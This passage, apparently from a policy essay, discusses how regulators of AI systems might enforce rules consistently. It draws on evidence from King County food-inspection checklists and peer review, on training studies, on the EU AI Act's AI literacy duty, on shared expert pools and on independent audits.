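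An AI inspector could easily make the mistake they describe. One vendor's technical file may lack a required section even though its software works well, while another vendor's file may be complete but describe an earlier version of its software. An inspector who only checks the files for the required sections would penalise the first vendor and pass the second.

In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka defends judgement for a different reason. He argues that officials have to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful at once, and that no rulebook can settle how to balance these demands in every case. But Zacka, who worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency for the book, also warns that daily pressure pushes officials towards a single attitude, such as indifference or a preoccupation with catching cheats. Colleagues with different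 attitudes can correct this by arguing about cases.

Both arguments depend on officials using their freedom well. Boston's housing staff used theirs to favour white tenants. Flexible enforcement may also benefit companies that can afford good lawyers, because those companies can bargain better.

Much of the measured inconsistency is hard to explain as good judgement. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho cites asylum cases in New York, where some immigration judges granted 6 percent of claims and others up to 91 percent, although the judges received cases without regard to merit. Bardach, Kagan and Zacka give good reasons to decide different cases differently, but those reasons hardly justify an outcome that depends on which official gets the case.

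### Written criteria and checklists

Legislators and managers often respond to inconsistency by writing more detailed criteria, as London's police did for facial recognition. Detroit went further and forbade detectives to go straight from a software match to a photo line-up. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017), a review of research on public agencies, cites evidence that sentencing rules can reduce differences between judges, but notes that overly complex rules can increase differences between officials. The American model food code, for example, runs to nearly 800 pages, so two inspectors may rely on different parts of it.

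A checklist should help by reminding officials what to look for. King County accidentally created a good test of this idea when it revised its inspection form in 2005. Inspectors had previously relied on memory. The new form added a checklist of critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, but inspectors still had to recall the rest.

Ho, Sherman and a colleague studied 15 violations whose wording had stayed the same. They compared how citations changed for items on the checklist and for items left off it, because a similar change in both would probably have had a cause other than the checklist. They also compared the same inspectors at the same establishments before and after the revision.

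*Do Checklists Make a Difference*, a Cato Institute summary, describes a study of 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009. It reports that checklists had no appreciable effect, and that the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate one. Making a particular violation more prominent, however, markedly changed inspectors' behaviour, even when the violation itself had not changed. The researchers concluded that agencies should simplify their codes and emphasise the greatest risks.

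Officials who are new to AI may need the reminders in a checklist more than experienced food inspectors did. But they cannot determine from a checklist whether a score "materially" influences a hiring decision, and a checklist has no effect if officials don't use it, as with New York's enforcement workbook. Procurement templates are similarly limited because a vendor can fill in every box without giving the buyer any useful information.

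### What training can do

Training should help when officials misunderstand a rule or a technology, but Ho and Sherman found virtually no systematic evidence on whether training new officials improves their decisions. They found more research on courses for people already in the job, though much of it concerned doctors and teachers. Courses for doctors slightly improved their performance and their patients' health. The most effective courses were longer and interactive, used several teaching methods and brought together small groups from one discipline. However, one of the reviews behind this finding showed signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Results for teachers were mixed, and many randomised trials found no effect on pupils.

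In India, researchers randomly selected police officers for courses lasting a few days, and crime victims became more satisfied with the police. This is encouraging, but victims can be satisfied even when an officer assesses the evidence incorrectly.

None of the training in this 2017 review was about AI, but the experiments Green reviewed suggest that training can reduce automation bias. The figures on American federal agents and UNESCO's figures on court staff measure how many people had received AI training or guidance, not whether their decisions improved.

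An authority could test a training course at little cost. It could draw lots to decide which half of its inspectors takes the course first, then give all the inspectors the same ten case files with known faults. If the trained half finds more of the faults without raising more false alarms, the course probably works. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the effect lasts.

### The AI literacy duty

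From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now help their staff develop AI literacy, through measures suited to what staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

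Legislators said they made the change because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller companies in particular. The new version took effect on 27 July. Regulators were to start enforcing the AI literacy duty on 3 August, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*, so the stronger wording was replaced before they could enforce it. The firm also reports that an Irish regulator had said publicly that the duty would not be enforced as a standalone matter.

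The duty covers public bodies that use AI, such as a police force or a job centre. A market surveillance authority does not fall under it merely because it inspects other people's AI, but its staff need expertise under Article 70, which is a separate and more demanding requirement.

Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) suggests how employers could comply. Everyone would learn what AI is and how it can fail, people who use a system at work would learn its limits, and those who oversee high-risk systems would have their competence assessed at least once a year. The level of training would depend on what people do with AI, not on their seniority. An official who buys a high-risk hiring tool would therefore need the deepest training, even if she never uses it.

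This is sensible, but employers lack a good way to measure the result, so an inspector who checks compliance with Article 4 will probably have to rely on attendance lists. Interface cites a review which found that the validated AI literacy tests were designed for students and the general public. It therefore advises against certificates for now, because employers might treat them as a formality. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, the AI Office has collected more than 40 examples of training and similar initiatives from companies and public bodies. It gathered them through surveys, so they are better evidence of what organisations offer than of what their staff learn.

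### Two inspectors in one kitchen

Of these remedies, peer review, in which officials of equal rank examine each other's work, has the best evidence. In Seattle, two inspectors watched the same restaurant prepare Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. King County's health department wanted to know how common such disagreements were and whether it could reduce them, so in 2014 it began working with Ho on a randomised trial.

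The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to peer review, while the other half worked as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer review group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague from that group. The two took turns leading inspections. They worked side by side but filled out separate forms, then compared their results, according to the department's own account, Public Health Insider's *Two heads are better than one* (2016). At weekly meetings, the group discussed the rules that had caused the most confusion, and the department wrote guidance on them.

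In 60 percent of the joint inspections, two inspectors looking at the same kitchen at the same time cited different violations of major rules. Ho and Elias (2019) add in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that this happened even when the inspectors agreed about the risks. The inspectors often differed over how the code applied to what they saw.

The researchers measured the effect of peer review using more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors recorded by 17 to 19 percent. It also made inspectors more consistent with one another, because most of the increase came from those who had been reluctant to cite violations. For example, if a lenient inspector went from recording two violations per visit to three while a strict one stayed at four, the average would rise from 3 to 3.5, or about 17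 percent, and the gap between them would halve.

The random assignment makes it unlikely that the peer-review group had dirtier restaurants or better inspectors to begin with. But the trial measured the combined effect of joint visits, weekly meetings and new guidance, so it is unclear which mattered most. More citations also do not prove greater accuracy, since nobody independently established how many violations each kitchen had. The people who ran the programme also reported its results.

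Inspectors had feared that reviewing each other would cause resentment, but many found it useful. One wrote, "I do not feel so alone, which is nice." Three others mentioned what they had learned from Ray Solis, an inspector for 18 years, who routinely asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart because a slicer that looks spotless can hide bacteria inside.

The department later extended peer review to all its food inspectors, once a month or every two months. According to Ho and Elias, inspectors still differed substantially, so the county also allowed for these differences when it began displaying ratings at restaurants in 2017. It compares each restaurant with others in the same postal area, where the same inspectors mostly work. A strict inspector therefore does not put a whole neighbourhood at the bottom of the county's ranking.

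Over the first 18 months of the ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although a separate team of observers, who issued no reports to restaurants, found no appreciable change in the risks. Inspectors seem to have become more reluctant to cite a violation once a restaurant could lose its good rating over it.

### Would peer review work for AI inspectors?

An AI inspector's finding can have much bigger consequences than a poor restaurant rating, including a fine of up to €15 million. If higher stakes made food inspectors more lenient, higher stakes could also make AI inspectors more lenient, and peer review might not prevent it.

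King County also had many inspections to compare, because its department was responsible for about 11,000 establishments. Market surveillance authorities have no high-risk cases yet and may have only a few people to handle them when the duties begin. Pairing inspectors at random would achieve little in a team of three, and pairing takes time in a team of any size. If ten inspectors work in pairs one day a week, they complete about five days' worth of inspections that day instead of ten. The authority loses roughly a tenth of its weekly inspection capacity, plus the time spent in meetings.

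A lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Solis could teach his colleagues about meat slicers because he knew how they worked, but if nobody in an office understands how a hiring model can discriminate, pairing officials will not help much. They may just make the same mistake more consistently, for instance by agreeing to treat only trained software as AI and so wrongly excluding every expert system.

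Peer review could be easier for AI than for food safety in one respect, because officials in different cities can read the same file, while two food inspectors have to visit a kitchen together. An authority could send one vendor's exemption record to two colleagues, ask each to classify the system independently, and then have them discuss any disagreement. Small authorities could do this together, across borders if necessary. They might have a lot to discuss, given that six data-protection authorities reached different decisions about Clearview.

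Judges and police officers have tried similar forms of peer review. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to compare the sentences they were considering. One of the Detroit judges reported that the discussions affected about a third of sentences. In Oakland, California, police officers with a record of complaints or violent incidents could discuss their cases with senior colleagues instead of facing formal disciplinary review. Participants appeared to become less aggressive, but budget cuts ended the programme. Neither example is strong evidence, because the judge was assessing his own group and the officers chose to take part, but both show that peer review is feasible in professions that value their independence.

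### Borrowing specialists

Officials who lack expertise can also ask for help from a pool of outside experts that the European Data Protection Board keeps for national authorities. One of the pool's projects produced a checklist for auditing AI systems. The checklist gives officials in every country the same starting questions, although someone still has to judge the answers.

The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts. It mainly advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, but national authorities can also ask for its help. The Act also provides for testing centres that can examine systems for authorities and give them technical advice. National inspectors will probably need these services most after December 2027, when they begin to examine high-risk systems.

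The advisory bodies are still new. The AI Act's scientific panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes representatives of companies and civil-society groups, had adopted its rules of procedure a week earlier.

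A field experiment in American patent examination offers some evidence about outside advice. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, had scientists review patent applications for examiners, who must judge whether an invention is new. The benefits were smaller and the costs higher than expected. Scientists who know a field well may not know what a patent examiner has to decide.

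AI specialists and officials could have the same difficulty, as the Vienna court and its expert did. Specialists also cannot help an office that does not consult them, such as New York's consumer-protection department. Few authorities can afford their own experts, so sharing them is worthwhile, but each authority needs at least one person who can recognise a technical problem and ask a specialist the right question.

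### Audits from outside

An outside auditor can find mistakes that an office has overlooked or would prefer not to see. The New York State Comptroller's staff found such mistakes when they rechecked New York City's review of hiring-software audits. But Ho and Sherman concluded from limited evidence that checking decisions afterward, through audits or appeals, generally works less well than continuous methods such as peer review. One reason is that officials may never hear the results. An American government review found that most judges who decide disability claims were not told what quality checks had found in their own decisions.

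Audits work better when auditors do not depend on the organisations they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who often underreported pollution. In a two-year trial, researchers had some auditors paid from a central fund instead. Those auditors reported more accurately, and the factories they examined reduced their pollution. New York employers choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring software, so they too could look for a lenient one. The city could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, though employers would presumably resist losing the choice.

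Appeals have a different weakness because they cover only the cases someone chooses to contest. Ho and Sherman cite research finding that American immigration appeals failed to make judges' decisions more uniform because the cases reviewed were unrepresentative. Other researchers noted that an immigration judge could most easily avoid review by granting the applicant some form of relief.

Officials who enforce AI rules may be tempted to do little if auditors look only at penalties and appeals. A company will usually challenge a large fine, but a job applicant who never learned that software rejected her will not challenge an inspector's decision to close the file. Auditors should therefore also check a random sample of the complaints that officials dismissed and the exemption files they accepted.
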